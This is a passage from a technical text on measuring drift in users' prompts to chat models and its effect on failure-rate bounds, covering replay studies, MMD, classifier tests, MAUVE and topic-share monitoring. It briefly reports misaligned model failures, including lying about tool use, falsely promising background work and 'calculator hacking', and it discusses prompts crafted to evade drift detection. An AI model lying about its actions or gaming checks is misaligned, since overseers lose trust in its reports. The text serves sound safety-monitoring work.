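Failure rates also changed while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes, above the 75th percentile, were between deployments. This suggests that a bound on a failure rate can go out of date without a new release.

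It is unclear how much of the weekly variation came from drift, because during these deployments OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments, all of which count as behaviour change.

The weekly samples may also be too small to show much. OpenAI analysed about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's fourteen-week deployment, or about 15,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in each week's sample.

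The researchers conclude that replaying the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts. They had used conversations from a longer period, partly to allow for seasonal changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) likewise describes its estimates as reflecting one point in time, because both the traffic and the company's processing and grading systems drift.

The simplest forecast is that each failure rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, this forecast was about as accurate on average as Deployment Simulation, which was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When failure rates have changed little, a recent live measurement can be more accurate than a new simulation, which has its own errors.

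### Replaying chats from 2023 and 2024

Williams and colleagues tested a much larger change in inputs using WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. WildChat's creators collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The OpenAI researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response.

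Forecasts based on conversations that were two to three years out of date, and from a different group of users, had a mean error of a factor of 2.44 against live failure rates. Replaying recent ChatGPT traffic gave a factor of 1.75. Both figures include the environment error. The older conversations made the average forecast about 40% worse, which is a surprisingly small penalty for a rough estimate of common failures.

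Some errors are much larger than the average, however. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll extend the test to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. A developer who relied on one of the worse predictions could therefore report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate was close to 1 in 10,000.

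Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background, were about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6 they report for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so a few extreme values may be responsible. Still, it makes sense that WildChat would do worst in these six categories, because few of the sampled conversations would have given a model the chance to mishandle a long task. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

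Old prompts can still trigger a new failure. GPT-5.1 was the first of these models to engage in calculator hacking, and it did so about as often on WildChat prompts as in live use. People wrote those prompts long before the model existed, so in this case the new failure came from the model.

### Using the observed movements to set a margin

Ordinary drift seems to raise failure rates far less than the worst case allows. OpenAI has not published the distance between the two sets of conversations, but even a very small distance would allow a larger increase than the one observed. For a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, a total variation of only 0.00015 (0.015% of prompts) allows an increase by a factor of 2.5, and traffic must have shifted by much more than that over ten weeks.

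A developer could therefore use 2.5 as a provisional margin for ordinary drift in a chat product. In the running example, the pre-release bound of 0.0001 would become 0.00025. To keep the failure rate within 0.0001 after such drift, the developer would need a pre-release bound of 0.00004, which requires 75,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. A margin based on the worst-case limits would require too many tests to be practical.

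This margin is a judgement based on one company's experience, and it does not have the 95% confidence of the original bound. It is also safest for failures about as common as those in the study. GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, which includes the running example, but a claim of 1 in 10 million is far below that range. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure this rare would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations. If such a failure depends on a few unusual prompts, a small group of new users could multiply its rate many times over.

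The margin may not hold after a major product change either. The researchers warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. If a chatbot gains access to users' email, for example, people will send requests that had no equivalent in earlier traffic. The poor WildChat predictions for tool use suggest how wrong an estimate based on the old conversations could be. A developer who adds such a feature should run new tests before release.

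### Whether larger drift does more damage

If a greater distance between old and new prompts always meant more failures, a developer could monitor that distance and retest when it passed a threshold. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared distance with loss of performance in 192 pairs of prompt sets from the English-language part of WildChat.

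Some pairs separated earlier prompts from later ones. Others separated users by location, or by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on the old prompts and the responses OpenAI's models had given, and a second copy on data that matched the new prompts. Both copies then answered 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which response was better. The researchers trained 81 models in all, one for each combination of three base models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and 27 training sets.

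They measured the similarity of the prompts with several methods, including MAUVE. MAUVE compares the embeddings of two sets of texts and gives a score near 1 when the sets are alike and near 0 when they differ greatly.

| Prompts separated by | Pairs | Mean MAUVE | Old-prompt model lost | Old-prompt model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
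| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random split | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |

By MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the model trained on the old prompts lost about twice as often across user groups as across periods. Prompts from different locations were far less alike than those from different user groups, but the loss rates were almost the same. User groups were also the least shifted of the three by the other three measures, which used embeddings, shared phrases and how predictable the prompts were to a model.

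A model can give a good, safe answer and still lose to a better one, so an 87% loss rate does not mean an 87% failure rate. The researchers also started from a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, which removed many of the prompts most relevant to safety.

Even as a measure of quality, the 44% for time is only slightly above the roughly 41% of comparisons that two equally good models would each lose if the share of ties stayed the same. The newer data therefore gave a modest advantage. Seegmiller and Preum did not run the same comparison on random splits, which would have shown directly how often a model loses when there is no drift.

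The experimental design explains part of the gap between the time and user-group comparisons. In the time comparisons, the second model trained on data from the beginning of the dataset through the test period. For a test on month 7, only about an eighth of its training prompts came from that month. The rest came from earlier months, many of which the other model had also trained on. In the user-group comparisons, all of the second model's training prompts came from the group being tested, which gave it a much larger advantage.

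Repeated prompts may have increased that advantage. The researchers read a small sample of the prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with minor changes. Training data from such a group could have included near-copies of the test prompts.

These problems make it unwise to conclude that a change of users is twice as harmful as a change over time. The location results are a fairer comparison with the user-group results because in both, the second model trained only on prompts from the population under test, although it had 5,000 training prompts instead of 10,000 in the location test. MAUVE fell from 0.61 in the location results to 0.05 in the user-group results, while the loss rate rose by only one percentage point.

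Distance was more informative within one kind of drift. As the gap between the training and test periods grew, prompts became less similar and losses tended to rise. Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% across locations. A developer could reasonably treat a rising distance as a reason to investigate, but a threshold calibrated on changes over time could miss the arrival of a new group of users.

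## Measuring drift with prompt embeddings

Most long prompts occur only once, so a developer cannot compare two periods by counting how often each prompt appears. Developers usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, and drift can then be measured as the difference between the two periods' sets of points.

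Before measuring that difference, the developer has to decide which old prompts to compare against, how much of each conversation to embed, and which embedding model to use.

### Choosing the reference sample

The pre-release bound applies to prompts like those in the release test, so the test prompts are the natural reference. Traffic from the first few weeks after launch is plentiful and has the same format as later traffic, but using it as the reference would not reveal whether users' prompts already differed from the test prompts at launch.

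The gap between test inputs and live traffic can be large at launch. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft monitors the use of an AI assistant in its office software. Privacy rules prevent staff from reading the conversations, so a language model labels each one by features such as purpose, tone and length. The researchers then compare each label's share of live traffic with its share of a test set to calculate an alignment score. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they are no more alike than if the test set's shares were shuffled at random among the labels.

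A hand-written test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026, while a synthetic set that the team generated to match the traffic scored 0.917. The assistant's average grade for accuracy was 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic set, compared with 4.29 on the hand-written one. Some of the drop may have come from the way a language model writes queries, but the hand-written set was probably too easy. Comparing April's traffic with March's would not have revealed this.

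The developer also has to choose between a fixed reference and a rolling one, such as the previous week's traffic. A rolling reference can miss slow drift. Suppose group C (medication and self-harm) grows from 1% to 2% of traffic over 20 weeks. In weekly samples of 10,000 prompts, it gains about five prompts a week, while chance moves the count by ten or more. Each week therefore looks like the one before, although the failure rate has risen by 80% by the end. Comparing each week with the test sample, as a fixed reference, shows the whole change.

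A rolling comparison is still useful for finding when a sudden change began. The fixed reference should change only when a re-test updates the bound, at which point the new test sample becomes the reference.

### What to embed

In principle, the developer should embed everything the model receives, including the earlier turns. Embedding only the latest message takes less compute, but a follow-up question gets the same embedding whatever the conversation is about.

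An embedding of the whole conversation also covers the model's earlier replies, so a model update can move the embedding even if users behave as before. Embedding models also have a maximum input length, and many systems cut off whatever exceeds it. Even when everything fits, one sentence about self-harm in a long conversation about code may barely move the embedding. The web pages and files that an agent reads can be far longer than the user's request, so it makes sense to embed the request separately.

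Levit and colleagues built two versions of their labelling system, one for whole conversations and one for single queries read with all earlier turns. To check the labels, they had a language model write a query from a set of labels, then labelled that query. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch between the original and new labels was 0.186 for conversations and 0.153 for queries in context, so both versions are workable.

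Whatever the unit, the sample should contain only one item from each conversation, and ideally only one from each user. The tests below assume independent prompts, but messages from one conversation resemble each other far more than messages from different users do. Counting them separately would cause too many false alarms. The reference sample has to follow the same rule.

### Keeping the embedding model fixed

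Two embedding models generally give the same text unrelated coordinates. If the developer switches models and compares new embeddings with old ones, the measured distance will jump even if the prompts are the same. After a switch, the developer has to embed the reference prompts again with the new model, so it needs to keep the text of those prompts, not only their embeddings. It also has to recalculate every alarm threshold. A developer that rents an embedding model may have to switch at short notice when the provider retires it, which is a reason to use a model with downloadable weights.

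The steps before embedding have to stay fixed too. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for the search bar of an online design platform. Measured drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from gibberish or non-English queries, and the cause was a change in how the platform's own software processed them.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

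The maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, compares how similar prompts are within each period with how similar they are across periods. It uses a kernel, a function that converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. With x and x′ drawn independently from P, and y and y′ from Q,

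MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. If Q contains a new cluster of prompts, those prompts are similar to each other but not to the old ones, so MMD² is positive.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Here the distributions are of embeddings, so if the embedding model gives a harmless question and a disguised harmful one nearly the same coordinates, no kernel will separate them well.

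To estimate MMD², the developer replaces each average with the average over all pairs in the two samples, leaving out pairs of a prompt with itself. The result is rarely exactly zero even without drift, so the developer needs to know how large it can be by chance. A permutation test answers this:

1. Calculate MMD² for the old and current prompts.
2. Pool all the prompts, shuffle them, and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
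3. Calculate MMD² for these two groups, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "current" are arbitrary, and the real value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A test that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 will then raise a false one at most 5% of the time. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this guarantee holds for samples of any size, even though the developer tries only some of the possible shuffles.

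Most of the computation goes into comparing pairs of prompts, and two samples of 30,000 prompts each have 1.8 billion pairs. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version of the test that is hundreds of times faster but has less power to detect a real change, by a factor of about √2.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Many people set σ to the median distance between prompts, but this can work badly. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) took windows of 200 embedded texts, made the texts less diverse, and then adjusted the embeddings to restore their original mean and covariance. The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random altered window above a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MMD had an AUC of 0.60 with the median bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less.

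In other experiments, Kaleche replaced a small part of each window with a tight cluster of known radius. The best bandwidth was usually close to the radius, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 estimates, although individual ratios ranged from 0.65 to 4.07. Intuitively, a wide kernel averages a small cluster with everything around it, while few pairs count as similar under a very narrow one.

A developer rarely knows the size of a new cluster in advance, so trying several bandwidths is safer. The permutation test can still control false alarms if the developer combines the results into one statistic and recalculates it after every shuffle. For instance, the developer could divide each MMD² by its standard deviation under shuffling and take the largest result. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that values from different kernels are not comparable, so picking the bandwidth with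 the largest MMD² would be a mistake.

### Training a classifier to separate old from new

A second approach is to train a classifier to predict which period each prompt comes from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The developer takes equal numbers of old and current prompts, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. The developer then trains the classifier on the training set and measures its accuracy on the held-out set. If the accuracy is better than chance, the prompts from the two periods differ.

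Without drift, each guess has an independent 50% chance of being correct, so the accuracy on n held-out prompts has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, and an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level.

The best accuracy any classifier can reach is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. In the running example, change 1 (a one-point move from everyday writing to group C) has a TV of 0.01, so even a perfect classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time. For change 2 (a thirty-point move from everyday writing to coding), a classifier could be right up to 65% of the time. With 10,000 held-out prompts and a reasonably good classifier, the test would almost certainly detect change 2, which is harmless, but would miss change 1, which is harmful, about three times in four. By Lopez-Paz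 and Oquab's power formula, an 80% chance of detecting change 1 requires about 62,000 held-out prompts.

Accuracy discards information because it counts a barely correct guess the same as a confident one. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead. The odds that a prompt is current equal its likelihood ratio times a known constant, which is 1 when the samples are the same size. After change 1, an ideal classifier would give each prompt in group C a two-thirds probability of being current, or odds of 2 to 1, because those prompts are twice as common as before. Zollo and colleagues used the same relationship to estimate likelihood ratios for their adjusted bounds.

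With the classifier test, the developer also doesn't have to choose a bandwidth, and can read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as current. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the test to tell apart machine-learning papers on different subjects, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference every time for all five pairs of subjects, while the standard MMD test detected it 88% to 100% of the time. But nearly every document in that experiment differed from the other set, while only one prompt in a hundred does in change 1.

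*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes one drawback, that the prompts used for training cannot also be used in the test. A classifier may also reach high accuracy for trivial reasons. If the system prompt contains the date, for example, a classifier could separate the periods almost perfectly even if what users ask has not changed. The developer should remove such text before embedding and keep a separate record of changes to the system prompt.

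### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance is cheaper because it requires no comparison of pairs. It reduces each cloud of embeddings to its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction:

FD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2))

The first term measures how far the centre has moved and the second how much the spread has changed. Researchers often use this distance to compare generated images with real ones.

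Any drift that preserves the mean and covariance leaves the Fréchet distance at zero. Kaleche gives the example of a hollow shell and a solid ball, which can have the same mean and covariance. For prompts, this could happen if users stopped sending typical requests and started sending several kinds of unusual ones whose embeddings were centred on the same point. In Kaleche's altered windows, where the covariance was the same by design, monitoring the covariance alone gave an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.66.

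Small samples inflate the measured distance. An embedding with 1,024 dimensions has about 525,000 distinct covariances to estimate, and the estimation errors add up to a positive distance even when the traffic hasn't changed. A weekly sample of 2,000 prompts will therefore tend to look further from the reference than a sample of 20,000 from the same traffic. The developer should keep the sample size constant or use a permutation test.

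### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) presented a measure for comparing machine-written text with human writing. Seegmiller and Preum later used it on user prompts. The calculation starts by pooling the embeddings from both samples and using the k-means algorithm to group nearby points into clusters. This turns P and Q into two lists, each giving the share of a sample that falls in each cluster.

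The next step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P · ln(P/R), which measures how badly the shares R describe data that follow the shares P. It is infinite if P includes a cluster that R lacks. To avoid this, MAUVE compares each list with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, which is exactly 1 only if the cluster shares are identical.

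One axis mainly reflects prompts that are common now but were rare in the reference, and the other reflects the reverse. The first matters more for a failure-rate bound, because prompts that have disappeared cannot cause failures. However, the final score combines the two. Changes within a cluster do not affect the score.

In practice, the score for two samples from the same source is somewhat below 1. Scores for Seegmiller and Preum's random splits of the same data averaged 0.96, so a score of 0.95 in their setting would have been weak evidence of drift.

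Pooling the samples before clustering lets a new kind of prompt form its own cluster, but the clusters then differ from week to week, so scores from different weeks are not strictly comparable. Gupta and colleagues instead find the clusters in the reference sample and keep them fixed. This makes the weeks comparable but forces every new kind of prompt into the nearest old cluster.

### Nearest neighbours and topology

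Some newer tests use the arrangement of points more directly. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If the samples are the same size and there is no drift, about half should.

On artificial data with 250 points per sample, this test was weaker than MMD when the centre had moved and stronger when only the spread had changed. It also used less memory, so it could handle larger samples. On embeddings of real text, the formula for its threshold gave the wrong rate of false alarms, and a permutation test corrected this. The test is poor at finding a small new group of prompts because it counts only the neighbours of old prompts. If 1% of current prompts were of an entirely new kind, the expected share would rise only from 50% to about 50.25%, which is within chance variation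 even for 30,000 reference prompts.

Topological methods describe the shape of a cloud of embeddings. One of them, persistent homology, links points at increasing distances and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Yang (2026), in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, compared eight topological features with six conventional measures on three kinds of artificial drift. When the points moved into a new arrangement around the same centre, the best topological feature had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD. When only the shares of subtopics changed, conventional measures did better. Both changes in the running example are closer to this second case.

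Kaleche's results are less favourable to topology. On the altered windows, the best topological summary detected 75% of the changes at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while MMD with a suitable bandwidth detected all of them in less than a quarter of the computing time. Kaleche then used an optimiser to alter texts' embeddings without changing their mean, covariance, neighbour distances or a measure of their tails. Every detection measure based on those quantities fell close to chance, as did the topological one, but MMD still had an AUC of 1.00. This is some evidence for preferring MMD when people may be trying to avoid detection, although real attackers can change the embeddings only by changing the text of their prompts.

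### How a small group gets lost in the average

All the measures so far combine all traffic into one number, which makes a change in a small group hard to detect. For MMD, we can calculate the size of this problem.

Suppose that a fraction e of current traffic is of a new kind, with distribution N, and that the rest is unchanged. Then Q = (1 − e)P + eN. MMD is the distance between two averages, μ_P and μ_Q, where μ_P is the average of the kernel functions k(x, ·) over prompts x from P. An average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

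μ_Q − μ_P = (1 − e)μ_P + eμ_N − μ_P = e(μ_N − μ_P)

and squaring the length of both sides gives

MMD²(P, Q) = e² · MMD²(P, N)

If the new prompts make up 1% of traffic and their squared distance from the old ones is 0.2, the signal is 0.01² × 0.2, or 0.00002.

The noise depends on the sample sizes, m for the reference and n for current traffic. From the variance that Gretton and colleagues derive for equal samples, and its extension to unequal ones, the estimate of MMD² has a standard deviation without drift of about

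√2 · s · (1/m + 1/n)

where s measures how much similarity varies from one pair of prompts to another, after adjusting for prompts that are similar to everything. If s is 0.1, which is plausible for a Gaussian kernel, the signal reaches 2.5 times the noise at about 35,000 prompts from each period. If s is 0.3, it takes about 106,000. A new group that makes up 0.1% of traffic would require a hundred times as many prompts, because the required sample grows as 1/e².

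The developer in the running example has only 30,000 reference prompts, which limits how much collecting more live traffic can reduce the noise. Unlimited live traffic would remove the 1/n term but leave the 1/m term, which accounts for half of the noise when both samples contain 30,000 prompts.

The same calculation applies to a shift between existing groups. Change 1 replaces 1% of all traffic, taken from everyday writing, with prompts from group C, so MMD² is 0.01² times the squared distance between those groups. Change 2 replaces 30%, so the factor is 0.3². The table is based on an assumed squared distance of 0.2 between any two groups. For MAUVE, the groups are the clusters and c is 5.

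| | No drift | Change 1 (harmful) | Change 2 (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.018 |
| Best possible classifier accuracy | 50% | 50.5% | 65% |
| MAUVE | 1 | above 0.999 | about 0.90 |
| True failure rate | 0.0000628 | 0.000113 | 0.000066 |

The MMD² for the benign change is 900 times that for the harmful one. On any of these measures, an alarm threshold low enough to catch the harmful change would also catch the benign one.

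Better methods can reduce the required sample, but they need extra knowledge. If the developer knows that group C matters and can identify its prompts, counting them would detect change 1 about 80% of the time with fewer than 2,000 prompts from each period. Gretton and colleagues explain why no test can be this efficient for every change. For any fixed sample size, they can construct a distribution that differs from P but usually produces samples that look exactly like samples from P.

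### Which embedding model to use

Gupta and colleagues made an early attempt to compare embedding models for this purpose. Several of them worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The team sorted reference texts into ten clusters with k-means, assigned each new text to the nearest cluster, and compared the cluster shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their equal mixture.

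The researchers tested six ways of representing text. TF-IDF is based on word counts, Word2Vec on the meanings of single words, and BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder on whole passages. The other two, Ada-001 and Ada-002, were OpenAI embedding models. The researchers created drift by changing the share of certain categories in a set of newsgroup posts and a set of online comments. They also compared Amazon food reviews from 2006 and 2007 with reviews from later years.

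Word2Vec responded weakly to drift throughout, while TF-IDF and BERT did well in some tests and badly in others. The Universal Sentence Encoder and the two OpenAI models all did well, but none was consistently the best. Using more than six to ten clusters, or more than about 256 of an embedding's dimensions, added little.

The models are now old, and the findings about clusters and dimensions may not apply to small groups. In the newsgroup test of cluster numbers, 60% of the posts came from a single category, which ten clusters can easily capture. A group that makes up 1% of traffic would probably share a cluster with something much larger, and if it doubled, that cluster's share would hardly change. The researchers also judged models by how much the drift score rose, without comparing the rise with how much the score varies by chance.

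The team's experience from 18 months of use is less dated. Customers wanted to know what had changed as well as how much, so the team added example texts and a list of distinctive words for each cluster. In the search-bar case, the histograms of cluster shares had indicated that most of the drift came from a single cluster.

Later work suggests that detection depends on more than the choice of embedding model. In Kaleche's experiments, changing only the bandwidth took MMD from near-chance to perfect detection. Yang found that every method had only moderate power to detect changes in writing style. Such changes matter because phrasing can affect how often a model fails, as in the earlier experiment with formal and step-by-step prompts. Levit and colleagues avoid embeddings and have a language model label features they choose in advance, including style, but this can reveal changes only in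 those features.

An embedding model that ranks well on general benchmarks may still do badly at detecting harmful drift, so a developer can test it by simulating that drift. In the running example, the developer could split the reference prompts in two, add enough group C prompts to one half to double their share, and run the drift test. Repeating this many times shows how often the test would detect change 1 at a given sample size.

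### Why a distance cannot be converted into a failure rate

Embedding distances cannot be used in the inequalities that turn drift into an upper limit on the failure rate. Those inequalities require an upper limit on the total variation distance, the chi-square divergence or the largest likelihood ratio between the full distributions of prompts, and embedding measures do not provide one.

The classifier test comes closest to bounding the total variation distance (TV). Because no classifier can be more accurate than 1/2 + TV/2, an accuracy of 55% shows that TV is at least 0.10, apart from sampling error. The true distance could be larger if the classifier is poor or the embedding has lost relevant information. MAUVE has the same problem because it compares only cluster shares. The Fréchet distance does not give an upper limit on TV even for the embeddings themselves, since two sets of embeddings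 with no points in common can have a Fréchet distance of zero.

MMD has an inequality of its own. By definition it is the largest difference in averages between P and Q for any function in a certain class of smooth functions. If the failure probability f(x) is a smooth function of the embedding, then

r_Q ≤ r_P + B · MMD(P, Q)

where B measures how large and how uneven f is. B cannot be lower than the highest failure probability of any prompt, so if some prompts fail nearly every time, B is at least about 1. With B = 1, an MMD² of 0.00002 gives an MMD of about 0.0045 and an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.0046, or 46 times the pre-release bound.

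Even that may be too optimistic, because nobody knows B. B can be very large if f changes sharply between neighbouring embeddings, which can happen when a small change in wording turns a refusal into a harmful answer. If two prompts with different failure probabilities share an embedding, f is not a function of the embedding and the inequality does not apply.

### Significant drift and important drift

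A low p-value does not limit how high the failure rate could be. The permutation test and the classifier test both check whether P and Q are exactly the same, and for real traffic they never are. People send different prompts on Mondays and Saturdays, and a large enough sample will show it. With a million held-out prompts, a classifier accuracy of 50.2% has a p-value of about 0.00003, whether the difference is more recipe requests at weekends or more prompts about self-harm.

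A high p-value can be just as misleading, because the test may have too little data to detect a change. With 5,000 prompts from each period, an MMD test would usually find no significant change even if the share of group C had doubled.

The developer can learn more by comparing the distance with its usual range than by relying on a p-value. To find that range, the developer can calculate the distance between random halves of the reference sample, which shows the effect of chance, and then between the reference sample and many ordinary weeks, which shows the effect of normal variation. All the samples should be the same size. A week that falls well outside the usual range deserves investigation, whatever its p-value. Testing every week also adds false alarms that a single p-value does not account for.

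To investigate, the developer needs to know which prompts caused the change. For MMD, Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which with the sign chosen to highlight new prompts is

h(t) = (average similarity of t to current prompts) − (average similarity of t to reference prompts)

Prompts with the highest values of h come from the regions that have gained the most traffic. The classifier's most confident predictions can be used in the same way. Reading a hundred such prompts takes little time, and after change 2 most of them would be ordinary requests for help with code. A small group can be missing from the top of the list if a larger one grew at the same time, so it helps to also rank the prompts within each region of the embedding space.

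## Tracking topic shares and the population stability index

A single distance between two sets of embeddings may barely change when a small group of prompts doubles in size. A developer who sorts prompts into categories can detect the doubling by counting, and can multiply each category's share by its failure rate to estimate how much the drift affects the bound.

### Sorting prompts into categories

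One way to get categories is to keep the k-means clusters of the reference sample fixed and assign each later prompt to the nearest centre, as Gupta and colleagues did. Nobody has to define the categories in advance, but some clusters are hard to interpret, and a rare group may not get its own.

The alternative is to write a list of categories and have a language model label each prompt. Group C (medication and self-harm) can then have its own label, however rare it is. This takes more compute than finding the nearest centre, and it can only detect categories that somebody thought to list.

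### Prompts that fit no category

Fixed clusters don't account for new kinds of prompt unless the developer adds a "none of these" category for prompts beyond a maximum distance from the nearest cluster centre. If 99% of reference prompts fall within that distance, about 1% of incoming prompts should land in the extra category when nothing has changed. A rise to 3% suggests that people are sending something new.

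*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a system at Cisco that gets this category from its clustering method. The system reduces each embedding to ten dimensions, then uses the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense regions and mark the points outside them as noise. If the share of noise keeps rising from batch to batch, the system forms new, finer clusters.

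The labelling scheme that Levit and colleagues use at Microsoft has an "Other" label for prompts whose subject is not on the list and an "Unknown" label for prompts that the model cannot classify. Counting these separately makes sense because growth in "Other" suggests a new use, while growth in "Unknown" may only mean that prompts have become vaguer or that the labelling has gone wrong.

The release test will usually include a few prompts that fit no category. Finding no failures on those is little evidence about new prompts that fit no category in deployment, because the two groups may have nothing in common except being unusual. The developer should therefore treat the new prompts as untested.

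Categories eventually go out of date. Morandi and Viswanathan recluster when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current batch and the previous one exceeds 0.05, though they have not yet tested this rule on real traffic. Like any rolling comparison, the rule can miss slow drift. After reclustering, the developer has to sort the reference prompts into the new clusters and recalculate each cluster's share and failure-rate limit. The old grades remain valid, so this requires no new tests unless some new clusters contain too few graded prompts.

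### Errors in the labels

Suppose a labelling model recognises 90% of group C but also adds 1% of all other prompts to it. At release, when the true share is 1%, the measured share is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189

Change 1 doubles the true share, but the measured share rises only 47%, to 0.0278. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting 0.01 from the measured share and dividing the result by 0.9 − 0.01, which gives the true 2%.

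These errors also affect the group's failure rate. At release, about half of the prompts labelled as group C belong elsewhere and almost never fail, so the labelled group fails 0.24% of the time. After change 1, the labelled group contains a larger share of real group C prompts and fails 0.32% of the time. A failure-rate limit from the release test could therefore be too low, even though the model handles every kind of prompt as well as before.

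An update to the labelling model can look like drift. If the update raised the rate of wrong additions from 1% to 2%, the measured share of group C would rise from 1.9% to 2.9% with no change in traffic. The developer should keep the labelling model and its instructions fixed, and relabel the reference sample after any update.

Levit and colleagues improved their scheme using the check described earlier, writing queries from labels and labelling them again. The model kept confusing the same pairs of labels, so the team merged categories it could not tell apart, split some that were too broad, and rewrote definitions. The average mismatch fell from 0.282 to 0.158.

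Rare labels were less reliable. For example, queries meant to express curiosity or uncertainty were often labelled neutral. This is a concern for safety monitoring because the riskiest prompts are often rare. The check also cannot detect a misunderstanding shared by the writing and labelling steps, so a developer still needs a sample labelled by hand.

### Dividing prompts by risk as well as topic

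Failure rates can vary as much within a topic as between topics. Suppose 80% of group C is routine questions about medicines, with a failure rate of 0.0002, and 20% is conversations about self-harm, with a failure rate of 0.0242. The group's overall failure rate is then 0.005, as in the running example.

If self-harm conversations grow to 40% of group C and routine questions shrink, the group's failure rate can nearly double, to 0.0098, while the group stays at 1% of traffic. The overall failure rate then rises to 0.000111, above the pre-release bound of 0.0001, but a table of the three groups' shares would show no change.

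The developer should therefore split a topic wherever there is reason to think failure rates differ within it. Besides subject matter, it can help to divide prompts by language, conversation length, whether the model has access to tools, or the score a safety classifier gives the user's messages. Each split leaves fewer tests per category, so splitting a topic that is safe throughout only weakens the limits.

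The categories should depend on what users send, not on how the model responds. If the developer sorted conversations by whether the model refused, for instance, a model update could change the shares without any input drift.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly summarise the change in a set of shares with the population stability index, PSI. If p is a category's share of the reference sample and q is its share of current prompts, then

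PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

No term can be negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. PSI is zero only if every topic's share is unchanged.

PSI is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different value depending on which distribution comes first. Adding the two directions gives

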